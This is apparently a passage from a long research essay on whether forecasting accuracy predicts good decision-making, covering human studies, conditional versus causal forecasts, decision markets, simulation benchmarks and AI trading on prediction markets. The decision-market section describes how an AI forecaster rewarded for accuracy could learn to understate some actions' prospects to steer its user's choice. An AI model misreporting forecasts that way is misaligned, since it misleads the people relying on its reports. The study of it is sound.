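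Mellers and colleagues also combined several measures of judgment into one score for each survey. The score's correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. These correlations are fairly strong, but they probably overstate the link among ordinary forecasters, because comparing an extreme group with everyone else inflates the correlation. The groups also differed in other ways. The superforecasters had worked in teams, while the other forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probability. The students were much younger and had not yet earned a degree.

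Researchers have also used reasoning tests to find good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, presents a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy. But the test includes real forecasting questions, so it partly uses people's forecasts to predict their forecasting accuracy. According to the blog Telling the Future, an earlier draft of the paper reported that the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation.

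Some of the tests given to forecasters involve decisions. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists Adult Decision Making Competence among them, and *Telling the Future* mentions that applying a decision rule was one of the skills linked to accuracy. This is evidence that good forecasters can work out which option best fits a stated set of preferences. A negotiator also has to come up with the options and decide what matters while the other side tries to mislead her, and none of these tests measures that ability.

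### Is intelligence the common cause?

A link between forecasting and decision-making might exist only because intelligent people are better at both. Mellers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and forecasting accuracy. They also cite a study of students in which intelligence had an average correlation of 0.28 with coherence, or how well people follow the rules of logic and probability. If intelligence were the only connection between forecasting and coherence, the correlation between them would be 0.23 × 0.28, or about 0.06.

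Intelligence, as measured by these tests, is therefore too weak a factor to produce a strong link between good forecasting and good decisions by itself, although better tests might give higher figures. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also found that skill at using base rates and updating probabilities predicted forecasting accuracy even after allowing for general intelligence. Both skills should help with decisions too. Education and willingness to put in effort probably also improve both forecasting and decisions.

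If forecasting skill itself improves decisions, training someone to forecast should help them make better choices. But if good forecasting and good decisions both come from education or effort, the training might improve only the forecasts.

### Leaders who forecast badly

Some people hold powerful jobs despite being poor forecasters. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) asked senior finance executives at substantial companies for a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time, so the executives were badly overconfident about markets.

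Even so, calibration may still be useful to a finance chief. Much of the job is raising money, controlling costs and negotiating with banks, and a forecast of the whole stock market matters little for most of that work. Other people in the firm can also correct an executive's mistakes.

Selection makes successful leaders especially hard to learn from. Imagine 1,000 managers who each stake their division on a project with a one-in-ten chance of success. About 100 will succeed, and many of those will be promoted. A survey of top executives would include plenty of people who had been overconfident and turned out to be right, but not the 900 whose projects failed.

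*Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes a tension between forecasting and leadership. A forecaster should keep doubting and revising, but a leader has to decide, often quickly, and give others the confidence to follow. The book's main example of someone who managed both is the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke. He expected plans to fail on contact with the enemy and wanted officers to think critically, but he also expected them to act with determination once they had decided. His commanders told their subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how.

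So doubt and decisiveness can go together, but a person can have one without the other. Someone who correctly gives a plan a 60% chance of success may still delay until the opportunity has passed, or announce the decision so hesitantly that nobody carries it out, and their forecasting score would not show either fault.

### What a trial would have to show

None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive better forecasts or training, so they cannot separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effects of other factors that accompany it. The Good Judgment Project's training modules improved people's accuracy, but the tournament scored only their forecasts, not any decisions based on them.

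A trial could teach forecasting to a random half of a group of purchasing managers, then compare what the two halves pay for supplies over the next year. A second trial could give half of the managers accurate forecasts instead of training. If only the forecasts helped, that would show that good information is valuable, but it would be no evidence that learning to forecast improves people's decisions.

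Such trials have to be large because luck has so much effect on the results of real decisions. If training improved managers' results by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much results vary from person to person), a researcher would need about 1,600 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. An improvement twice as large would still require about 400 per group.

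### Does the link carry over to AI systems?

Even a strong correlation between forecasting and decision-making ability in people would be weak evidence about AI. People who forecast well usually have other abilities too, as well as some experience of bargaining, keeping promises and being deceived. An AI system can forecast well without any of this. For example, a program that repeats the market price would do at least as well as most entries on ForecastBench's market questions, but it could not choose between two offers in a negotiation.

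Specialised forecasting systems are much more capable than that program, but developers can improve the systems' scores in ways that do not affect decisions. They can average several runs of the same model, correct its calibration afterwards or give it a better news search.

A forecasting system's accuracy may not come from its language model. Xu and colleagues cite a study of several systems that combined a language model with other forecasting methods. When the language model was removed, the forecasts stayed as accurate or improved. If a company used the language model from such a system as a negotiator, the system's forecasting score would not indicate how well the model negotiates.

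There is also an argument for expecting a stronger correlation in AI than in people. Developers improve general-purpose models by using more computing power, more data and better training methods, which tend to improve many abilities at once. A newer model will therefore often be better than an older one at both forecasting and negotiating. But this does not help someone choose between two current models, as these invented scores show:

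| Model | Released | Forecasting score | Negotiation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Last year | 60 | 50 |
| B | Last year | 62 | 48 |
| C | This year | 68 | 65 |
| D | This year | 70 | 63 |

Across all four models, the correlation between forecasting and negotiation scores is 0.93, but among models from the same year, the one that forecasts better negotiates worse. Evaluators should therefore compare models of similar age and general ability before treating a forecasting score as evidence about decisions. They would need about 85 models to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably, and more in practice, because many models come from the same few developers and are closely related.

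The reasoning tests that identify good human forecasters may not identify good AI forecasters. Mellers and colleagues adapted one of these tests, a problem about breast cancer, from a text published in 1982, so a language model may have seen the solution in training. A correct answer would then be weak evidence of how well the model updates its beliefs on a new question.

Experiments that are expensive to run with people are easier to run with AI systems. Researchers can give thousands of copies of the same model the same decision, supply half with accurate forecasts and half with poor forecasts, and measure how much accurate forecasts improve the decisions. They can also test a model's decisions before and after training it to forecast. If the training improves its forecasts but not its decisions, a higher forecasting score gained through that training is not evidence of better decision-making.

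## Asking for forecasts that depend on an action

Two advisers know that their government is about to mobilise its reserves, and with that in mind each puts the chance of an attack this year at 10%. The first believes that mobilising deters the enemy and cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. The second believes that it alarms the enemy and raises the risk from 5% to 10%. If the government mobilises in every such crisis, the advisers will always give the same forecasts and get the same scores, even though they would give opposite advice on whether to mobilise.

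To tell the two advisers apart, the tester has to ask what would happen without mobilisation, rather than ask more questions of the same kind, and then observe some crises in which the government holds back. If the true risk in those crises is 50%, the first adviser would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the second, who says 5%, would have 0.45. The tester would need about 39 such crises to detect the difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula in the earlier section on scoring. If the government held back in one crisis in ten, the tester would have to wait for about 390 crises.

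### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even a long record that includes decisions to mobilise and decisions not to can mislead, because governments don't mobilise at random. A conditional forecast, which statisticians write as P(A | B), is the probability of event A given that one observes event B. A causal forecast, written P(A | do(B)), is the probability of A if someone takes action B, regardless of what would have led them to take it.

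The two differ when something influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose that half of all crises are tense and half are mild:

| | Tense crisis | Mild crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government mobilises | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of attack if it mobilises | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of attack if it does not | 40% | 4% |

Mobilising halves the risk of attack in both kinds of crisis. But attacks follow 18% of mobilisations and only 10.5% of decisions not to mobilise, because the government mostly mobilises when an attack is already likely. Conditional forecasts of 18% and 10.5% would therefore be perfectly calibrated, but a government that treated them as advice would stop mobilising, because mobilising would appear to raise the risk. The causal forecasts, which estimate the effect of the choice itself, are 11% with mobilisation and 22% without.

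Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of a market on the risk of nuclear war if the US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order would suggest that the president was in an aggressive mood and might take other risks, so the conditional probability would include the danger from those risks. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* has a similar example, in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power in North Korea affects both who wins a US election and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack.

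One way to get a causal forecast is to make a conditional forecast for each state of the common causes and then average them:

P(A | do(B)) = Σ P(c) × P(A | B, c),

where c stands for each possible state. In the table, c is tense or mild, and the risk with mobilisation is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. With ten yes/no causes there are 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but cheap for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works. The forecaster has to think of every important common cause, and has to leave out anything that the action itself changes, such as the enemy's state of alert after the mobilisation.

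Some developers already treat the two kinds of forecast separately. FutureSearch's product guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends one tool for events outside customers' control and another for their own choices. This separation is sensible, but the guide offers no evidence that the causal forecasts are accurate.

### Decision markets

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using prediction markets to compare actions. A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each action. Once trading ends, the decision-maker looks at the prices, chooses an action and cancels all bets in the markets for the other actions.

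*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how this can reward lying. A manager will hire one of two developers, and the market currently gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the market pays for improvements in the Brier score, the expert earns an average of (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 for correcting A's figure, but only if the manager hires A.

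An honest expert leaves B at 80%, so the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. A dishonest expert could raise A to 70% and lower B to 65%. The manager would then hire A, the worse developer, and the expert could expect to earn 0.01. Nobody would discover that 65% was wrong, because B would never start the project.

An AI system would face the same incentive if its developers rewarded it for accuracy and its user always took the action that looked best in its forecasts. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated learning agents in such a market. In most runs, the agents learned to report much as they did when the incentives favored honest reporting, but some learned to understate the prospects of certain actions.

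### Sometimes choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty the best policy for every belief an expert might hold only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The manager could usually hire the developer who looks better, but hire the other one time in 20. The market then pays

(1/d) × improvement in score,

where d is the probability with which the manager picks the action actually taken. The expert receives this payment with probability d, so d cancels out, and on average each forecast counts as much as if its action were certain. The honest expert now expects to earn 0.01. The dishonest one expects the same 0.01 for A but loses (0.80 − 0.65)² = 0.0225 for B, and ends up 0.0125 worse off than by saying nothing.

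The proof assumes that experts think only about the forecast they are making, care about their average payment and don't mind who gets the job. The remedy is also expensive. One time in 20, the manager hires the developer who looks worse and pays or charges the expert 20 times the usual amount. If the manager chooses at random less often, these hires become rarer but the payments and charges get larger, and the manager's worst possible loss grows without limit as d approaches zero.

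Researchers have looked for ways to avoid the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast a proxy for the outcome, which would let the decision-maker always take the action that looks best. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) suggests asking a single expert which action to take, and paying that expert so that the best advice earns the most. This works without randomness for a wide range of the decision-maker's preferences, but it rewards the choice of action, so a tester learns less about the forecasts behind it.

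Random choice is practical for small, frequent decisions, such as which of two reminder letters to send to customers who pay late, but no government will decide at random whether to mobilise.

### Information that arrives after the forecast

Choosing at random would also prevent a distortion that affects even honest forecasters. Dynomight describes a market where people bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. Only the coin with the higher price is flipped, and all bets on the other are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails.

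Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a contract on B is worth more. If traders learn that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it and the holder will win. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the holder will get a refund. So the price of B reflects both the chance of heads and what traders expect to learn before the flip.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses a real market that Bolton Bailey ran on this case. Bailey revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, though they all knew that A had the better chance. Hanson accepts that prices are biased when information arrives between the price and the decision, but he thinks decision-makers can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the timing of a decision just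 before making it. If the timing is uncertain, they can run a market before each possible decision and include waiting as an option.

This is a good answer for a scheduled decision such as a board vote. It would be harder to apply in a crisis, when leaders act on secret intelligence as it comes in. A tester who uses conditional questions should collect the forecasts right before the decision, and give the forecaster as much of the decision-maker's information as possible.

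### ForecastBench-Sim

In a simulation, unlike in real history, the tester can see what follows from both choices. The US intelligence research agency IARPA therefore used simulations in FOCUS, a programme on judging how history would have gone if someone had acted differently. Hundreds of people made predictions about the simulated outcomes.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. In each game, several computer-run civilisations build cities, develop technologies, trade and fight. The researchers stop the game at turn 60 and write a report of about 300 lines, including maps, that covers each civilisation's money, cities, technologies and government. A model reads the report and forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. One question is whether a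 civilisation called Komi, which has 19 cities at turn 60, will have more than 25 at turn 240.

There are 4,655 yes/no questions and 2,310 that ask for a range of values for a quantity, such as the size of a treasury, all from 11 games. Another 727 questions ask about facts already in the report. Models answered those almost perfectly, so their forecasting errors do not come from misreading the report.

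The researchers ran 30 models on the yes/no questions and report most results for nine of them. GPT-5.1 had the best average Brier score, at 0.220, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, at 0.313. The table gives the nine models' average scores at three horizons. It also shows how closely the rankings of the full set of models matched their rankings on ForecastBench's data-series questions and on Epoch AI's index of general capability (1 would be perfect agreement).

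| Turn forecast | Average Brier score | Correlation with ForecastBench | Correlation with capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.205 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 210 | 0.287 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 270 | 0.264 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| All seven horizons | 0.220 to 0.313, depending on the model | 0.43 | 0.48 |

By turn 210 the models did worse on average than a forecaster who always says 50%. On the questions about values, their average error grew almost fivefold between turn 90 and turn 270. Lee and colleagues also cite a companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), in which a model badly underestimated losses. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. All of these models are at least about a year old, so current ones may do better.

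The correlations suggest that forecasting in the game draws on some of the same abilities as forecasting real data series. But because they come from ordinary forecasts, they do not show that a model with a high ForecastBench score understands the effects of actions.

To test that directly, the researchers copied saved games at turn 60 and changed one thing. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. They told the model about the change, asked for a new forecast, and let the altered game run on. For all nine models, the new forecast was on average closer to what happened than the original, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

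These gains are small, and part of the gain from the gold may have been easy. The richest treasury in the sample report held 455, so a model could improve its treasury forecast just by adding 500. Predicting how a change of government affects a civilisation's growth takes more understanding.

Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo control with Claude Opus 4.5 to check whether the word "if" alone changes a model's forecasts. The model's Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 when the condition changed nothing in the game, and 0.360 when the condition was a switch to a republic. The researchers reasonably conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition. But 0.360 is far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, so the control is no evidence that the model responded correctly, and the result is hard to reconcile with the positive gains. The altered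 games may have been harder to forecast, or the model may have overestimated the effect of becoming a republic.

The researchers call these tests demonstrations, and several things limit what anyone can conclude from them:

- The computer-run civilisations follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting them may not carry over to human opponents who adapt.
- There is no useful human standard yet. Ten people answered 24 questions, and their combined forecast (an error of 0.154) was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers (0.152).
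- Comparing one altered game with one original mixes the effect of the change with luck. The researchers propose running each game many times from the same starting point.
- The benchmark does not yet include conditional forecasts based on what happens naturally across many games, so it can't show whether a model confuses these with causal forecasts.

### Conditional questions and untried actions

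There is little evidence on how well AI systems answer conditional questions about the real world. Alexander reports, without giving figures, that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they did not fully grasp the idea of a condition. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was ahead of an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.

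People already use these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks a group of leading models each week about the risk of various catastrophes and how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The models' good scores on ordinary ForecastBench questions are not enough to justify relying on those conditional answers.

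Two studies from October 2026 help show when models can predict the effect of a change. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) used simulated systems in which the researchers controlled how a series responds to outside events. Leading language models scored best overall and forecast well when an event repeated values from earlier in the series, but every model did much worse when the event went beyond anything in the series' history. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) asked models to predict how much untried changes would improve AI systems. Giving them records of past experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between their rankings of the changes and the true rankings by 0.27 on average.

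In both studies, models did better when they could draw on relevant past cases. A strategist considering an untried move, such as a new kind of security guarantee, has few such cases, so a tester should report accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar actions separately.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomised experiments show what a treatment causes in the real world. They assign the treatment by chance, so no common cause can link it to the outcome. If a model forecasts the result before it is published, the tester can score that causal forecast against the result.

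*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as its prediction of the effect. Its predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects in an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public at the model's training cutoff. But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which matters to anyone deciding whether an effect is large enough to justify an action.

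*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well newer models predict the size of effects. Vivalt gave the models the plans that economists had registered for their studies and asked them to predict the results without searching the web. Nearly all the studies were randomised. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026. One question is how much a set of pricing offers would change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something.

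GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on the 862 questions from papers released since May, after its cutoff. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. This was also about 39% lower than the 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Five of the six models were also well calibrated, with 75% to 83% of results falling inside the ranges they had given an 80% chance.

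Leakage probably doesn't explain these results. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks or abstracts. The models also still beat the average-effect baseline after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best. Selection is a bigger concern, because she could match and standardise only a fraction of the 14,103 questions she began with, and well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast.

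This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can make useful causal forecasts. Its main weakness as evidence of strategic judgment is that the experiments mostly measure the average response of many people to a fixed treatment. Unlike shoppers who receive a discount, a rival government may respond to a mobilisation in whatever way does the most harm.

A forecaster can also predict the outcome of an experiment without knowing what the treatment does, just as the two advisers could both be right about the 10%. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) checks for this by comparing a model's predictions with and without the drug's identity, using 7,207 registered medical trials. Being given the drug's identity helped larger models more, and the benefit was barely detectable for two smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B.

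The researchers also replaced the real drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy medicine in trials for heart disease. The models then predicted smaller effects, and their forecasts were worse than with no drug name, so they were using what they knew about the drug. Some of that knowledge may have come from published results. Too few trials came after the Claude models' training cutoffs to check this, and for Llama, the benefit of seeing the real drug name on trials it could not have seen was small enough to be due to chance.

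A tester can do the same with strategic questions by asking each one with the real action, with the action hidden, and with an irrelevant action in its place. If the forecast hardly changes, the system is probably ignoring the action. The tester should also ask what would happen if the decision-maker did the opposite. The two advisers would immediately give different forecasts, 50% and 5%, but the tester would still need cases without mobilisation to find out who was right.

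## Making the forecaster act by trading on its forecasts

A tester can make a forecaster act by giving it money to bet in a prediction market. The forecaster then has to decide which questions to bet on, how much to stake, and when to buy or sell, whereas a forecasting benchmark sets the questions and usually counts them equally. Each bet also needs someone to take the other side, and that person may know more than the forecaster.

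### Order books, spreads and better-informed traders

Kalshi and Polymarket each run an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell a contract. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a minister resigns this month. The best offer to buy is 48 cents, and the best offers to sell are 100 contracts at 52 cents and another 100 at 55. The four-cent gap between 48 and 52 is called the spread. Someone who buys a contract at 52 cents and immediately sells it gets back only 48.

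Someone who wants 200 contracts has to accept both offers to sell and pays an average of 53.5 cents per contract. This extra cost of making a large trade, called the liquidity loss, can be high because many of these markets are small. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) reports that trading in Polymarket's market on US inflation for January 2026 totaled only $69,472.

Fees further increase the probability a buyer needs to break even. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) uses a fee schedule for Kalshi that charges 7% × price × (1 − price) for accepting an existing offer, or about 1.75 cents at a price of 52 cents. The buyer then breaks even only if the minister has a 53.75% chance of resigning. A forecaster who correctly says 53% is more accurate than a market centred on 50%, but has no profitable bet.

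A trader can avoid paying the spread by posting an offer and waiting, which also cuts the fee to a quarter. But this exposes her to adverse selection, because the people most eager to accept an offer are often those who know it is a bad one for the person making it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of resignation at 50%, which is right given the public information, and offers to buy at 48 cents. If one in ten of the people who sell to her already know that the minister will stay, and the rest know no more than she does, her contracts are worth an average of 0.9 × 50 = 45 cents, so she loses an average of three cents on each. To avoid this, she has to consider why somebody would want to sell to her, which she never has to do in a forecasting tournament.

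### When accuracy turns into profit

Some earlier prediction markets used a design of Robin Hanson's in which a program set the prices. A trader who moved the price to her own forecast could expect to earn exactly the amount by which her score beat the market's. Order books break that link, and Gu and colleagues work out what replaces it. They study a rule they call proper betting. In its version for the Brier score, the trader buys a contract when the forecast is above the price and sells when it is below, in proportion to the difference. On average it earns

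expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much better the forecaster's expected score is than the market's. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. For the Brier score, it is the sum of the squared differences between the two. If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, a forecaster who beats the market can expect a profit. In Hanson's design, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel exactly, so the expected profit equals the score gap.

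Gu and colleagues use an example with three possible outcomes to show that other ways of betting offer no such guarantee. The table adds the number of contracts a trader would hold under proper betting and under the Kelly rule. Gamblers use the Kelly rule to make their money grow as fast as possible when they know the true chances. Here it means dividing $1 among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast.

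| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Expected gain per contract bought | −0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Contracts under Kelly betting | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Contracts under proper betting (minus means sold) | −0.32 | 0.44 | −0.12 |

The forecaster and the market are both badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer to the truth. Its squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.9176, compared with 0.98 for the market, so the score gap is 0.0624. Even so, Kelly betting has an expected loss:

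0.8 × (−0.70) + 3.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.70 = −0.28.

Proper betting gains 0.32 × 0.70 = 0.224 by selling outcome 1 and loses 0.12 × 0.70 = 0.084 by selling outcome 3. The net gain of 0.14 equals the score gap of 0.0624 plus the divergence of 0.0776, assuming no liquidity loss.

The two rules differ because Kelly betting depends on the ratio of the forecast to the price, while proper betting depends on the difference between them. The forecast for outcome 3 is less than half the price, so the Kelly bettor buys the least of that contract, even though it is the only one that is underpriced. In percentage points, the forecaster disagrees with the market much more about outcome 1, and is right to disagree.

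This example is weaker evidence against Kelly betting than it seems, because the forecaster beats the market only on the Brier score. The logarithmic score determines how fast a Kelly bettor's money grows, and on that score the forecaster is worse than the market by 0.64. A Kelly bettor who beat the market on the logarithmic score would also have a positive expected profit. Anyone who claims that a forecaster beats the market should therefore always specify the score.

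A forecaster can also make money while being less accurate than the market. A trade on a single yes/no question is profitable on average if the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the price is 50 cents and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, but each contract it buys for 50 cents is worth 60 cents on average.

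### What happened when models traded

Four benchmarks published between late 2025 and April 2026 had language models bet on prediction markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which turns each model's forecasts into simulated $1 bets. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) let models skip markets and filled their simulated orders from recorded order books. Arora and Malpani replayed past trading and let an agent place orders every five minutes. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models real money to trade with.

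| Benchmark | Period | What the models did | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Events resolved before 11 October 2025 | 23 models forecast 1,367 Kalshi events | −5.7% for GPT-5, the best model |
| Arora and Malpani | January 2026 | GPT-4.1 nano traded on four Kalshi events, with $1,000 for each | −2.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 6–12 February 2026 | Seven models made 36,165 predictions on Polymarket, staking up to $10 a time | +17.6% and +6.2% for two models, −9% to −25% for five |
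| Zhang and colleagues | 12 January–9 March 2026 | Six models traded on Kalshi with $10,000 each | −16.0% to −30.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 February–9 March 2026 | The same six models traded on Polymarket | 0% to −2.7% |

GPT-5 forecast about as well as the market in Prophet Arena, with a Brier score of 0.184 compared with 0.187, but its bets returned only 94.3 cents per dollar. The betting rule staked a dollar on every market, however little the model disagreed with the price. Timing also mattered because several models were more accurate than the market long before an event, but prices reflected late news faster in the final hours. Since 76% of the events were about sport, the results are weak evidence of how well models forecast strategic questions.

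In the real-money test, an early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February but finished down 20.0%, so a test that ended in the first week of February would have shown a profit. Models lost much less on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets, than on Kalshi, where they could not. This might mean that models do better when they can choose, but they also traded less on Polymarket. One model made no trades there, and Claude Opus 4.5 made 86, compared with its 886 over the longer period on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether better choices or more favourable prices explain the smaller losses.

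The two profitable models in PolyBench may have been lucky. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash earned 17.6% although only 62% of its bets won, while Gemini 3 Flash earned 6.2% and won 75% of its bets. A few successful long shots returned more than 1,000% each. Cheng and colleagues report that MiMo's average return per trade was only 0.02 standard deviations. Even with 5,100 independent trades, that average would be about 1.4 standard errors above zero, too little to rule out chance. Both models' profits also shrank sharply as stakes rose towards $1,000, because larger orders used up the best offers.

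Arora and Malpani's agent used a small, old model and lost far more than a program that traded at random, which lost 0.13%. The agent traded 2,077 contracts, while the random program traded 83. The agent lost about 5.3 cents per contract and the random program about 6.2, so the agent's main mistake was trading too much. A simple rule that bought when a price fell well below its recent average, and sold when it rose well above, gained 1.67%, nearly all of it from one market on the price of Bitcoin. The rule did not forecast any event, so a trading profit does not prove that the trader can forecast.

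### The same forecasts with different stakes

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies five rules to the same forecasts and prices, drawn from an archive of 59 trading decisions on Polymarket, to separate forecasting from trading.

| Rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stake $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Make the same trades, but stake more where the gap is larger | 58 | −55.5% |
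| Stake $10 only where the gap exceeds five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| Stake $10 on trades that pass checks on risk, confidence and liquidity | 42 | −4.7% |
| Make those trades, but set stakes at a quarter of the Kelly amount, with limits | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always saying 50%. The second rule, Gu and colleagues' implementation of proper betting for the Brier score, did worst. Their theorem guarantees a profit only to forecasters who beat the market, so this result does not contradict it. When forecasts are bad, betting most where they differ most from the price increases losses.

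The profit from the last rule is weak evidence that it works, because it comes from 42 trades, some still unresolved, and the researchers designed the rule themselves. The spread of more than 70 percentage points is more informative because it shows that, with identical forecasts, the choice of trades and stakes determined whether traders made a profit or lost more than half their money.

Training for accuracy can even make trading worse. Wang and colleagues cite *The Losing Winner*, a 2025 paper by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which training a model to pick the right outcome more often reduced its trading return, and the most accurate agent lost 14.8%. This can happen if a model learns to back favourites at any price. Someone who pays 95 cents for $1 contracts that win 90% of the time loses an average of five cents on each. Gu and colleagues also cite Joshua Della Vedova's *Who profits from prediction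 markets? Execution, not information* (2026) for the finding that forecasters whose predictions beat the market's often fail to profit from it.

### Profits with newer models

Some simulations have shown profits. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), two models given extra training in forecasting gained $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430 across 1,265 Polymarket questions. The simulation charged them one cent above the market price for each contract.

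Gu and colleagues tested more recent models, using 94,453 forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. Five combinations, including ones with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were clearly more accurate than the market, and proper betting on their forecasts returned 26% to 39%. Another, based on GPT-5.5, was less accurate than the market but still returned 17%, because its forecasts differed so much from the price. Eight of the 18 combinations lost money.

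Bet size also affected returns here. Claude Fable 5's forecasts returned 29% with properly sized bets but about 2% with an equal stake on every market. Full Kelly betting wiped out the simulated bankroll for many models because it sizes bets as if the forecast were exactly right, so one large error can lose nearly everything. The simulation used real buying and selling prices but assumed that any amount could be traded at those prices, so actual returns would have been lower.

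The researchers then gave an agent running Gemini 3 real money to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It turned $200 into $360.67, a gain of 80%, by trading in 129 markets. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. The agent paid real spreads and fees, so the result shows that a small trader can make money this way, but the researchers say the result is too small to establish a reliable advantage. One of them works at Kalshi Research, and Kalshi benefits when people believe that skilled trading pays.

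*LiveTradeBench* (2025) extends live contests to shares. It ranks 21 models by profit on the stock market and, separately, on Polymarket. Profits on shares are harder to interpret. A share never resolves to yes or no, so there may be no probability to score alongside the return, and even a careless investor makes money when the whole market rises. Luck also dominated the investment results in the M6 competition.

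### Companies' claims

The largest reported profits come from people who sell AI forecasts. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that the founder of Preseen said its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by general rises and falls. The blog's author believes both claims, but neither comes with published accounts. Both companies gain customers if people believe them, and developers whose systems lost money have no reason to mention it.

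Even if the Preseen claim is true, it would be little evidence of how the system would perform with larger sums. The founder said he could not multiply the money as much again, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

### What a trading profit measures

Trading tests parts of decision-making that a forecasting score leaves out. A good trader has to keep bets small when unsure, wait for a better price, and often do nothing. In the real-money test on Kalshi, holding cash would have beaten all six models.

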